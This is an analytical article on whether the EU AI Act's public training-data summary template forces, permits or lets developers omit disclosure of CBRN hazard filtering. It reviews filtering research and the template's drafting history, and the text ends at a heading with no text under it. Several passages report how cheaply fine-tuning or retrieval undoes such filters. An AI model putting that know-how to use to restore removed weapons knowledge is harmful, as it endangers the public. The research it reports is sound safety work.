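# EU AI Act training-data summaries and the disclosure of hazard filtering

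## What is hazard filtering, and who would learn of it under the AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that offer large, multi-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the material they trained those models on, and to keep a fuller record for regulators. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary is meant to make training data more transparent, so that people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, can exercise their rights.

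Before training a model, some developers remove text that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. This is called hazard filtering. A researcher, a business customer or a regulator may want to know whether a developer did it, and how thoroughly. The AI Act has no provision specifically on hazard filtering, so whether they find out depends on more general rules about training data and safety.

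### How a hazard filter works

Hazard filtering removes dangerous material from the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. The model picks up most of its factual knowledge at this stage, so filtering limits how much dangerous knowledge it acquires. Developers can also train the model afterwards to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge remains in the model, and a user who gets around the refusal can often extract it.

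The developer first chooses which topics to exclude. This is hard because much of the relevant writing is dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. For example, a paper on how influenza mutates as it spreads among mammals is useful to people who design vaccines, but it could also help someone who wants to cause harm.

The developer then scores each document. One method is to use software to count how many terms from a keyword list the document contains. This is cheap, but it does not distinguish a weapons manual from a hospital leaflet that uses the same words. A classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples, takes context into account and returns a probability that the document is hazardous, but running one over hundreds of millions of documents costs money.

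The developer then sets a threshold and removes the documents that score above it. A lower threshold removes more of the dangerous text but also more ordinary biology. The developer may replace the removed documents with others so that the model still trains on the same amount of text. After training, the developer tests the model on questions close to the hazard and on unrelated ones. The fairest test compares the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered collection, which requires a second training run.

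### What the experiments found

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the whole procedure. The team, drawn mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of open-weight models, whose internal numbers, or weights, anyone can download and alter.

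The team used an existing language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then checked every training document against the resulting list. In the main training phase, 91.58 percent of documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and passed without further review. The rest could go to a classifier. The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents of the final phase. This reduced removals there to 4.96 percent, and the team filled the gap with documents the classifier had cleared. Running the classifier took less than one percent of the computing used for training.

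The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, one on unfiltered text. They tested all of them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the version that scores each answer separately, which prevents a model from guessing by comparing the options. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

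O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so a search tool may give them the information that the filter removed. Fine-tuning combined with such passages defeated every defence the team tried. The models were also weak by commercial standards, and WMDP-Bio measures factual recall rather than the ability to make a weapon.

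Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a smaller effect in its own experiment. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) covered all four CBRN areas and compared six ways of scoring documents. The team had no labelled documents, so it used language models to write harmful and harmless examples. A classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one figure, with a maximum of 1). It was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so the team used a much smaller classifier that scored 0.94.

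Chen and colleagues also tried the Sonnet-based classifier as a second check after the small one. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model with no filtering. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A high classifier score in a developer's account of its filter therefore doesn't prove that the filter worked.

Filtering with the small classifier alone had a modest effect. The team trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 percent reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of them. That figure is correct, but a reader who saw it alone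 would probably picture a larger effect. Ordinary abilities showed no significant drop. The team did not test fine-tuning attacks or name any released model that Anthropic trained with this filter.

Research in 2026 has made filtering more precise but has also cast doubt on how long its effects last. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) blanked out individual tokens and left the rest of each document in place. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the reduction was equivalent to about 30 times less compute. With token-level filtering, a paper can stay in the training data without the model learning from its sensitive passages.

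Filtering looks less durable once the cost of undoing it is measured. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that work on protein sequences. This reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored it, at a cost of 47 to 79 dollars in computing time for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. Obtaining that text may be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make.

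Developers can also combine filtering with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while pretraining on already filtered data. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to reach the level of an unfiltered model.

A developer that says only that it "filtered CBRN data" could have used anything from a crude keyword list to a tested, layered defence. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how well it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they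 worry about copyright claims.

### Whom the AI Act covers

The Act places its training-data duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both terms. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of product. A provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. Companies based outside the EU are also providers if they offer the model there.

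"A wide range" is vague, so the European Commission has issued guidelines with a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Each *Deep Ignorance* model falls below this threshold, at about 2.3 × 10^22 operations by a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per training token). The protein models are also below it, and they do not generate language. The test is only indicative, but the Act's disclosure duties will often not apply to small research models, which are the source of most public detail about filtering.

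Systemic-risk models are general-purpose models with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as those to public health or security, in addition to their other duties.

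The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises all this. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

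### Four places where a filter could appear

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out three documents that providers of general-purpose models must write. Systemic-risk models bring a fourth.

| Document | Who reads it | Where a filter could come up |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | The part on data processing, or a voluntary addition |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The account of how the provider selected and cleaned its data |
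| Downstream documentation | Companies that build the model into their own systems | A shorter account of the same subject |
| Safety reports for systemic-risk models | The AI Office, with a summarised public version in some cases | The description of measures that reduce risk |

Not every provider has to write all of these documents. If a model is released under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information public, its provider is exempt from the technical and downstream documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. The provider must still publish the public summary. This exemption matters for hazard filtering because researchers most often recommend filtering for open-weight models. The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk could run an elaborate filter and have to produce no document about its training data other than the public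 summary.

Confidentiality also differs between the documents. The duty to inform downstream companies expressly does not override trade secret protection. Authorities can receive trade secrets but must keep what they receive confidential, so a regulator may know the details of a filter that the public doesn't know about.

The safety reports are based on a different part of the Act. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks, and lets them demonstrate compliance through a code of practice. The resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and has a chapter on safety and security. Providers that sign it send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. A summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists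 filtering and cleaning training data among the code's examples of suitable safety measures. A filter therefore counts as a protection against misuse in this context, whereas in the other documents it would appear as one step in preparing data.

### Force, permit or avoid

For each of these documents, the law may require a developer to disclose its filter, permit it to do so, or let it leave the subject out. Which of these applies can depend on who would receive the disclosure.

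A duty forces disclosure if a provider cannot comply with it without revealing the filter. The duty to keep technical documentation is the most likely example. Annex XI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires information on "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". A provider that removed thousands of virology papers before training would struggle to argue that its documentation was complete if it left out that step. But only authorities that ask for the documentation would see it.

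A duty permits disclosure when the provider may include the information in the document but can comply without it. The European Commission explains that each section of the public summary lets providers add information voluntarily. A company that wants credit for its biosecurity work could describe its filter there.

A provider can avoid disclosing a hazard filter if it can answer every compulsory question truthfully without mentioning the filter. The public summary includes a question about the removal of illegal content. Suppose a company removes from its training data both images of child sexual abuse and lawfully published papers on how viruses spread. It could explain how it removed the images without mentioning the papers, on the ground that publishing the papers broke no law.

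## What must a developer write in the public summary?

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" of the model, "according to a template provided by the AI Office". The Digital Omnibus package has amended other parts of the Act, but the Commission's July 2026 version marks no change to this article.

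The article covers "content used for training", so a developer that deletes a virology paper before training can leave it out of the summary and still cover everything the article mentions. Recital 107 weakens the objection that a summary with an unexplained gap in its biology coverage is not "sufficiently detailed". (A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's aims and guides its interpretation, but imposes no duties of its own.) According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 107 Transparency obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. The recital's two examples of what a provider could write are a list of its main data collections and a narrative account of its other sources, both of which concern what went into the model.

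The European Commission says providers must use its template for the public summary. It published the template with an explanatory notice on 24 July 2025 and was still offering that version in May 2026. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so providers may write more than it requires but not less.

### The fields

The template is a six-page form with three sections. Most of its fields are compulsory, although some apply only if the provider used a particular kind of data.

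| Part of the template | Compulsory? | Does it concern what went in or what the provider left out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Yes | Neither |
| 1.3 Types, amounts and characteristics of data | Yes, with some flexibility | In |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Yes | In, plus the approach to selection if the provider used only part of a large dataset |
| 2.2 Licensed and other private datasets | Yes | In |
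| 2.3 Data crawled from the web | Yes | In, plus the limits the crawler respected |
| 2.4 User data | Yes | In |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Yes | In |
| 2.6 Other sources | Yes | In |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | Yes | Out |
| 3.2 Illegal content | Yes | Out |
| 3.3 Other information on data processing | No | Either |
| Boxes for additional comments | No | Either |

A developer could mention a hazard filter in response to three of the form's instructions: the one in 2.1 about using part of a dataset, the one in 3.2 about illegal content, and the optional one in 3.3.

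Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, give a rough idea of how little of the template deals with removing data. To grade published summaries, they split the template into 242 checks. Thirty concern the document as a whole, such as whether readers can find and open it. Of the other 212, only 17 concern data processing, including those on copyright. The count depends on how many details each field contains, so it is a poor measure of how important the fields are.

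### General information

At the start of Section 1 of the European Commission's template, the provider names itself, its EU representative if it is based outside the EU, the model versions the summary covers, and any existing general-purpose model that it modified. It also gives the date it placed the model on the market.

Part 1.3 covers the training data as a whole. The provider ticks each type of data it used and chooses one of three size bands for it. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The boundaries for images are 1 million and 1 billion, and those for audio and video are 10,000 and 1 million hours. These bands are very wide, and the upper limit of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the lower limit.

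Providers measure the data after pre-processing, which includes filtering, so the reported size excludes any hazardous text that was filtered out. Suppose a provider collects 6 trillion tokens and its filter removes 8 percent of them, close to the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed. The remaining tokens, about 5.5 trillion, fall in the same size band as the original 6 trillion, and the form has no field for the original figure.

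The provider must also describe the types of content in general terms. The template's examples for text include fiction, scientific text, press publications and source code. A provider that removed thousands of virology papers could still truthfully write "scientific text", as long as it kept some other scientific text.

The remaining fields cover the date of the newest data, whether the model keeps learning from new data, and the languages in the collection. Providers must describe other characteristics of the data only where the information is relevant, practicable to report and easy to obtain. Having little virology content might count, but the template's examples are national, regional and demographic characteristics.

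### Public and private datasets

Section 2 lists the sources of the training data. It defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection, and under its instructions, filtering a collection does not create a new dataset that the developer must list. A developer that removes weapons-relevant data from a public web archive can therefore list the archive under its usual name.

Part 2.1 covers datasets that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets of the same type (text, images and so on) that the provider used for training. The provider describes smaller datasets in general terms.

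Size again means size after pre-processing, so filtering can remove the need to name a dataset. Suppose a provider's public text datasets add up to 2 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at 60 billion. An archive of biology papers with 70 billion tokens counts as large, so the provider has to name it. If a hazard filter removes 15 billion of those tokens, the archive shrinks to 55 billion while the threshold barely moves, and the provider no longer has to name it. The template has a rule against splitting a dataset to get below the threshold, but no similar rule about filtering.

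Part 2.1 also contains the compulsory instruction that comes closest to covering a hazard filter. If a provider used only part of a large dataset, it must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". Unlike field 3.2, this instruction applies whether or not the omitted material was illegal. If a developer removed every document its weapons filter flagged from a public archive and trained on the rest, then on an ordinary reading it used only part of the archive and would have to give some account of how it selected that part.

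There are good reasons to doubt that the instruction applies that broadly. "Selecting those parts" more naturally describes taking the English pages of an archive, or the snapshots from certain years. The template gives filtering as an example of pre-processing, which suggests that its drafters distinguished cleaning a dataset from choosing parts of it. Almost every developer removes duplicates and spam from web data, so if every removal counted, the instruction would apply to nearly every large dataset and its opening condition would have little purpose. Neither the template nor the explanatory notice specifies how much a provider must leave out before it has used only "part".

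Even on the broad reading, the instruction requires only a "general approach", so a provider could probably comply by writing that it kept documents that passed its quality and safety filters. Readers would learn that a safety filter existed, but not that it targeted weapons. The instruction also applies only to large public datasets. The template has no equivalent for smaller public datasets, private datasets or pages that the provider crawled itself.

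Providers disclose much less about private datasets, which part 2.2 divides into two groups. For data that it licensed commercially from rightsholders, a provider only has to say that it signed such agreements and which types of data they covered. The notice's justification is that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and so already know about them. The second group is all other private datasets, such as those from data brokers. The provider names the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes their content in general terms. A developer that licensed a scientific publisher's whole archive and then discarded the virology journals would tick "yes" for having signed an agreement and "text" for the type of data, and neither answer would reveal that it had discarded the journals.

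### Crawled data

Part 2.3 covers pages that the provider collected with its own crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy their contents. The provider must name the crawlers, explain their purpose and behaviour, give the period of collection, and describe the content collected and the kinds of site visited. Behaviour includes whether a crawler respects paywalls, password protection and robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which pages crawlers may visit. Because these examples are all restrictions that site owners impose, a provider that kept its crawler away from a site because it hosted weapons manuals would probably not need to disclose that decision.

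The provider must also list the top 10 percent of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content scraped from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 200,000 domains would list 20,000, while a small firm with the same data would list 1,000.

Only domains whose content the provider used for training belong on the list, so the provider can leave out a site if a filter removed everything from it. The rule is less clear for partly filtered sites. Domains are ranked by the size of the content "scraped", and the instructions do not specify whether to measure that before or after filtering, although they do for public datasets. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* also notes that size could mean file size, number of tokens or something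 else. Both choices could change a domain's rank.

For domains not on the list, the notice recommends that providers answer requests from rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest. The publisher of a virology journal could ask whether a provider had scraped its site and trained on protected works there. Answering is voluntary, and a "no" would not reveal whether the provider had filtered the journal out or its crawler had never visited the site.

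### User data, synthetic data and other sources

In part 2.4, providers state whether they trained on users' conversations with their AI models or on data from their other products, such as email or social media. If they used data from other products, they describe those products in general terms.

Part 2.5 covers synthetic data, meaning training material that another AI model generated. The provider names the models that produced it if they are on the market, and gives some information about any others, including its own unreleased models. However, the instructions exclude the use of AI models to clean data, and so exclude the classifiers that many hazard filters rely on. A provider would also not have to report synthetic examples like those of Chen and colleagues in this part, because they were used to train the classifier, not the final model.

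Part 2.6 covers the remaining data sources, including offline material, books that the provider digitised itself, and data that people labelled or wrote for it. A developer that pays people to write examples of a model refusing weapons questions must describe that source here, but one that filters out weapons-relevant data has nothing to enter, because filtering adds no data. The summary can therefore omit filtering, even though it lasted longer than refusal training in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

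### Data processing

The three fields in section 3 cover what providers do to their data. Field 3.1, on copyright, requires the provider to state whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describe how it respects opt-outs. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The only exclusions this field covers are of works whose rightsholders have opted out, so a developer that drops a paper because it is dangerous has no reason to mention it here.

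In field 3.2, the provider must give a general description of its measures to avoid or remove illegal content. The template's examples are blacklists, keywords and classifiers, which are also the usual components of a hazard filter. The field covers only content that is illegal under Union law.

Field 3.3 is open-ended and optional. The Commission encourages providers to disclose other measures they took before or after training, if these are relevant to "rights protected under Union law". A hazard filter is a measure taken before training, but its connection with rights is less obvious, because its main purpose is to protect the public from attacks, not to help anyone enforce a claim against the provider.

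The explanatory notice lists the freedom of science among the rights that the summary should support, and it explains that more transparency can help academics evaluate a model's limitations and the risks of its data. A filter creates such a limitation. For example, someone planning to use a model for vaccine research would want to know that its developer had removed much of the virology from the training data.

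### Permission to say more

A provider may disclose its filter voluntarily. The notice allows providers to go beyond what Article 53(1)(d) and the template require, and it does not limit this to information about rights. A provider could describe the filter in the box for additional comments under public datasets, next to the name of the archive it filtered. The template does not prevent it from adding the share of documents it removed or the results of its tests.

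Voluntary statements carry some risk. Under the notice, providers should report accurate and comprehensive information in good faith, with no exception for optional fields. A developer that used a short keyword list and then wrote that it had removed "all CBRN content" might have to justify the claim to the AI Office, which can check summaries and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. A developer that is unsure how well its filter works may find it safer to leave the optional field empty.

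Disclosures of this kind would also be hard to compare. The template relies on free text, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers' answers varied so much in form that they were difficult to grade consistently. One provider could describe its filter in a sentence and another in two pages, and both would have used the box correctly. The scoring system used by Blankvoort and colleagues offers a small incentive to write more, because it gives marks for optional fields as if they were compulsory.

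### Which training and which models the summary covers

The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment (training that shapes how a model behaves). It does not have to cover material that a model only retrieves while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it. A company could therefore sell a model trained on filtered data with a search tool that may retrieve the removed material, and it would not have to mention the tool in the summary.

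Open-source models need a summary too. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider, and so must write a summary, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The company's summary then covers only the data it added.

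Reversing a hazard filter can take far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attack that used less than a thousandth. A company that restored dangerous knowledge to a large open-weight model in this way and released the result would normally not have to publish a summary. But the one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission might decide that such a change affected systemic risk enough to make the company a provider.

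One summary can also cover several models if its contents would be identical for each. Suppose a provider releases two versions of a model, one trained on a filtered collection and the other on the full one. One summary could cover both if the size bands, named datasets and other answers are the same and the provider doesn't have to mention the filter in any field.

### Publication and updates

Providers must publish the summary by the time they place the model on the EU market. It must appear on their official website, where people can easily find it, and alongside the model wherever they distribute it. In practice, summaries have no standard location, so Blankvoort and colleagues had to look for them through search engines, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages.

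Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. A provider can do this by offering a download, building the model into a chatbot, or giving access through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. A model that a developer keeps to itself will therefore usually have no published summary. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* excludes models still used only for research, development and prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model. The duties also do not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. The European Commission counts other internal uses as placing the model on the market, such as when a company depends on the model to provide a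 service to its customers.

The rules are less clear when a company keeps one of the most advanced models for internal use. Recital 97 adds that systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception for internal processes does not cover them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system for internal use. But Article 53 applies to providers, which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market, and a recital cannot add a duty that the articles do not contain. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer.

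After publication, a provider must update the summary if it trains the model on further data that changes the summary's answers. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. WilmerHale notes that the Commission has not defined how much further training triggers this duty. Only new training data triggers it, so a developer that learned a year after release that its filter had missed thousands of documents would not have to publish an update under this rule. It would presumably have to correct the summary if the summary had said the filter was complete.

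Providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish, and their records may be incomplete, especially for data they collected years ago. If a provider cannot supply a required answer despite its best efforts, or could do so only with disproportionate work, it must say so in the summary and justify the gap. This rule covers only information that the template requires, so a provider that has lost its records of an old hazard filter does not have to explain the gap unless the filter also removed illegal content or the provider had to describe it under part 2.1.

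## Why does the template ask about illegal content and not dangerous content?

The field on illegal content was originally broader. On 17 January 2025, six months before the Commission published the template, the AI Office presented an outline to a working group on the Code of Practice. The slides, the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), include a field called "Removal of unwanted content", where a developer with a weapons filter would have had to disclose it. By July the field covered only illegal content, and the explanatory notice does not mention the earlier wording.

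### The two versions of the field

Under the draft, a provider would describe the content it considered unwanted in its training data, then list the measures it took to avoid or remove it. A February 2025 note from the law firm Jones Day, *European Commission's AI Code Of Practice And Training Data Summary Template*, describes the field in the same way.

| | Draft, 17 January 2025 | Template, 24 July 2025 |
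|---|---|---|
| Title | Removal of unwanted content | Removal of illegal content |
| Who or what decides which content counts | The provider | Union law |
| Does the provider describe the content? | Yes | No |
| What it writes about its measures | A list | A general description |
| Examples of measures | Blacklists, keywords, model-based classifiers | The same three |
| Filtering by the people who compiled a dataset | Optional to mention, with no need for a full list | Not covered separately |
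| Stated exclusions | None | Details of business practices, trade secrets, data selection practices |

Suppose a company had used the stricter filter from *Deep Ignorance*, which removed every document that its list of biology terms flagged. Under the draft, the company would have stated publicly that it didn't want text related to biological threats in its training data, and that it removed such text with a keyword list. The slides did not call for it to disclose the terms on the list, the share of documents removed or any test results.

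The provider decided what was "unwanted", but a company that filtered out virology papers could hardly have claimed that it wanted them. It could more easily have avoided disclosing the filter by being vague. The slides set no minimum level of detail, so the company might have written only "harmful content", without saying whether that meant insults or information about weapons.

Under the July template, the same company can leave the biology filter out of its summary if the papers it removed were lawful. The final text also excludes "data selection practices", and gives selection that increases a model's capability as an example. A hazard filter reduces capability, so it doesn't fit the example well, but a company could still argue that any choice between lawful documents is data selection.

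Other changes removed detail in some places and added it in others. The final template has three wide bands in place of the draft's field for the number of tokens, images or minutes of video. The copyright field also lost some detail. The draft covered the removal of opted-out works after collection, while the final instruction refers to measures "before and during data collection". But the threshold for naming a large public dataset fell from 5 to 3 percent, so providers have to name more of them.

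The slides were only an outline. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers, right holders see approach to EU training data template*, described them as a preliminary approach, and the law firm Slaughter and May, in *How to train your GPAI model*, expected further discussion of a full draft in the following weeks. The wording may therefore have gone through other versions before July.

### A duty that began with copyright

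*Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) traces Article 53(1)(d) to amendments by the European Parliament. Organisations representing authors and other rightsholders had complained that developers were training generative models on their members' work. The Parliament's 2023 amendment specifically addressed copyrighted training data.

A company that mines a work must respect opt-outs and must have had lawful access to the work. An author who doesn't know whether a developer used their book can't check either condition. A list of sources helps with this, but a description of a hazard filter usually wouldn't, since a novelist doesn't benefit from learning that a company removed papers on how viruses spread.

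The wording that became law is broader than the Parliament's. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, point out that Recital 107 refers to training data "including" material protected by copyright. The word "including" would be unnecessary if the duty covered only copyrighted material. They wrote for the CSPLA, the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright. Their mandate was limited to that subject, but they concluded that the duty also extends to personal data and should deal with bias in training data.

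### Two proposals, and their answers on filtering

Warso and Keller work for Open Future, a European think tank, and Gahntz for the non-profit Mozilla Foundation. Their June 2024 proposal contains a model template with a section on data processing, where providers would describe steps such as filtering, cleaning and "detoxifying" in enough detail for readers to understand how and why they used each filtering method. Providers would also explain how this processing may have changed the data, and state whether their filtering had gone through an ethical review.

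The June version gave outliers and anomalies as examples of what a filter might remove. In a second version that September, Open Future (2024) added "potentially harmful content", which plainly covers instructions for making weapons. A provider would have had to explain how and why it removed such content. If its filter had also removed a lot of ordinary virology, its answer to the question about changes to the data should have shown that.

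Bensamoun and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion on filtering, although they wanted far more detail about sources. For material that is not free to use, their template would have providers list every web address they collected from, with the date, even if the list ran to billions of lines. But they held that publishing information on filtering would breach trade secrecy. They compared sources to ingredients, which the public may know, and filtering methods to part of the recipe, which the company may keep secret. The only exclusions their template covers are those made to comply with EU law, such as excluding opted-out content and pirate sites.

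One argument for leaving filtering out of the summary rests on the Act's use of "content" instead of "data". On this reading, "content" means sources in general, and "data" means material that someone has already organised and filtered. The argument is weak because Recital 107 uses both words for what the summary should make transparent.

Their argument from trade secrecy is also inconclusive. As they explain, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and EU law can require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. A keyword list or a classifier's threshold may well meet that definition, but the mere fact that a company removes text about nerve agents seems less likely to.

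Bensamoun and colleagues accept that a summary of unfiltered sources will include works that the developer later removed and never trained on. In a dispute, the developer could prove this in confidence to an authority or a court. That may be enough for copyright, where a rightsholder complains about a particular work. Hazard filtering has no obvious complainant, so developers might never disclose the details this way.

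Less than six weeks after the French report, the European AI Office used the same comparison in its slides: "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The slides also included the field on unwanted content, so in January the AI Office evidently believed that a company could describe what it removed, and with what kind of tool, without giving away the recipe.

### What the consultation showed

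The AI Office prepared its draft after a public consultation that ran from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and drew over 430 responses. The consultation covered general-purpose models as a whole, so the number of responses does not indicate how many people had a view on filtering.

According to the European AI Office, industry respondents opposed disclosing "specific data treatment processes", algorithms, individual works, web addresses and the exact composition of the training data. They warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities or harm a provider's competitive position. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted a work-by-work account of the sources, and argued that companies should not use trade secrets to withhold essential information. They also asked for "data-cleaning standards", but the Office's slides mention these only in connection with synthetic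 data, so the request is weak evidence that they wanted to know about filters on ordinary web text.

A second round of comments followed the January presentation and closed two weeks later. One of the AI Office's three questions was about data processing "essential for legitimate parties", a description that at that point included the removal of unwanted content. In the slides, the Office invited comments from the copyright working group, whose members probably knew more about licensing than about biosecurity. The European Commission reports that the final template takes into account comments from 111 stakeholders, including model providers, business associations, rightsholders' organisations, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. The Commission also discussed the draft with a subgroup of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and with a working group of the European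 Parliament.

Some of the industry's views are public. Three days before the presentation, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) launched its own template. The first principle in CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) is that transparency must not compromise model safety, trade secrets or confidential business information. Yet companies using CCIA's template would explain how they select training data, and some might have mentioned a filter there. Another trade association, BSA (2025), submitted comments on 30 January, which it later summarised as a call for a more general approach and for the protection of trade secrets.

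*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper from early 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, comes closer to discussing hazard filtering. It lists "methods for addressing harmful content" among the disclosures that risk exposing trade secrets. The paper objects to a draft of the Code of Practice, not the template, but it is evidence that someone lobbying on these rules wanted to keep such methods private, as well as the names of datasets.

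Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), by contrast, objects that the January field would let providers decide for themselves what was "unwanted", leaving rightsholders, researchers and consumer organisations without legal certainty. Open Future and Mozilla also asked for more information on filtering methods, which can help outsiders assess whether and how a provider is trying to prevent harmful output. They had discrimination and consumer protection in mind, but a biosecurity researcher could make the same argument.

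### Purposes beyond copyright

The explanatory notice gives the summary purposes beyond copyright, so readers might expect it to cover dangerous content. In paragraphs 7 to 12, the European Commission begins with intellectual property and then adds data protection and consumer rights. The summary may also help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse its training data is, and so guard against discrimination. Researchers may use it to study the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The last purpose is fair competition. For instance, the summary could show whether a company trained its model on the output of another company's model.

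The Commission gave more weight to helping rightsholders than to the other purposes. Paragraph 8 states that transparency "should help" rightsholders and that the information "is needed" for them to exercise their rights, but it uses "may" for each of the other purposes. The template's fields follow similar priorities, with a separate compulsory field for copyright opt-outs but none for anonymising personal data or correcting bias.

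The template is more accurately described as being about legal rights, with copyright first, than about copyright alone. Its illegal content field includes child sexual abuse material and terrorist content among its examples. Protecting the public against attacks is not listed among the purposes. The passage on research comes closest, but it refers to data that a provider used, and a hazard filter affects only data that the provider did not use.

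In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso writes that the notice reflects the range of interests that the think tank and Mozilla had identified, but that the template requires less detail than they had asked for. She warns that a company could comply with the illegal content field with boilerplate, such as a sentence about "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

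### Possible reasons for the change

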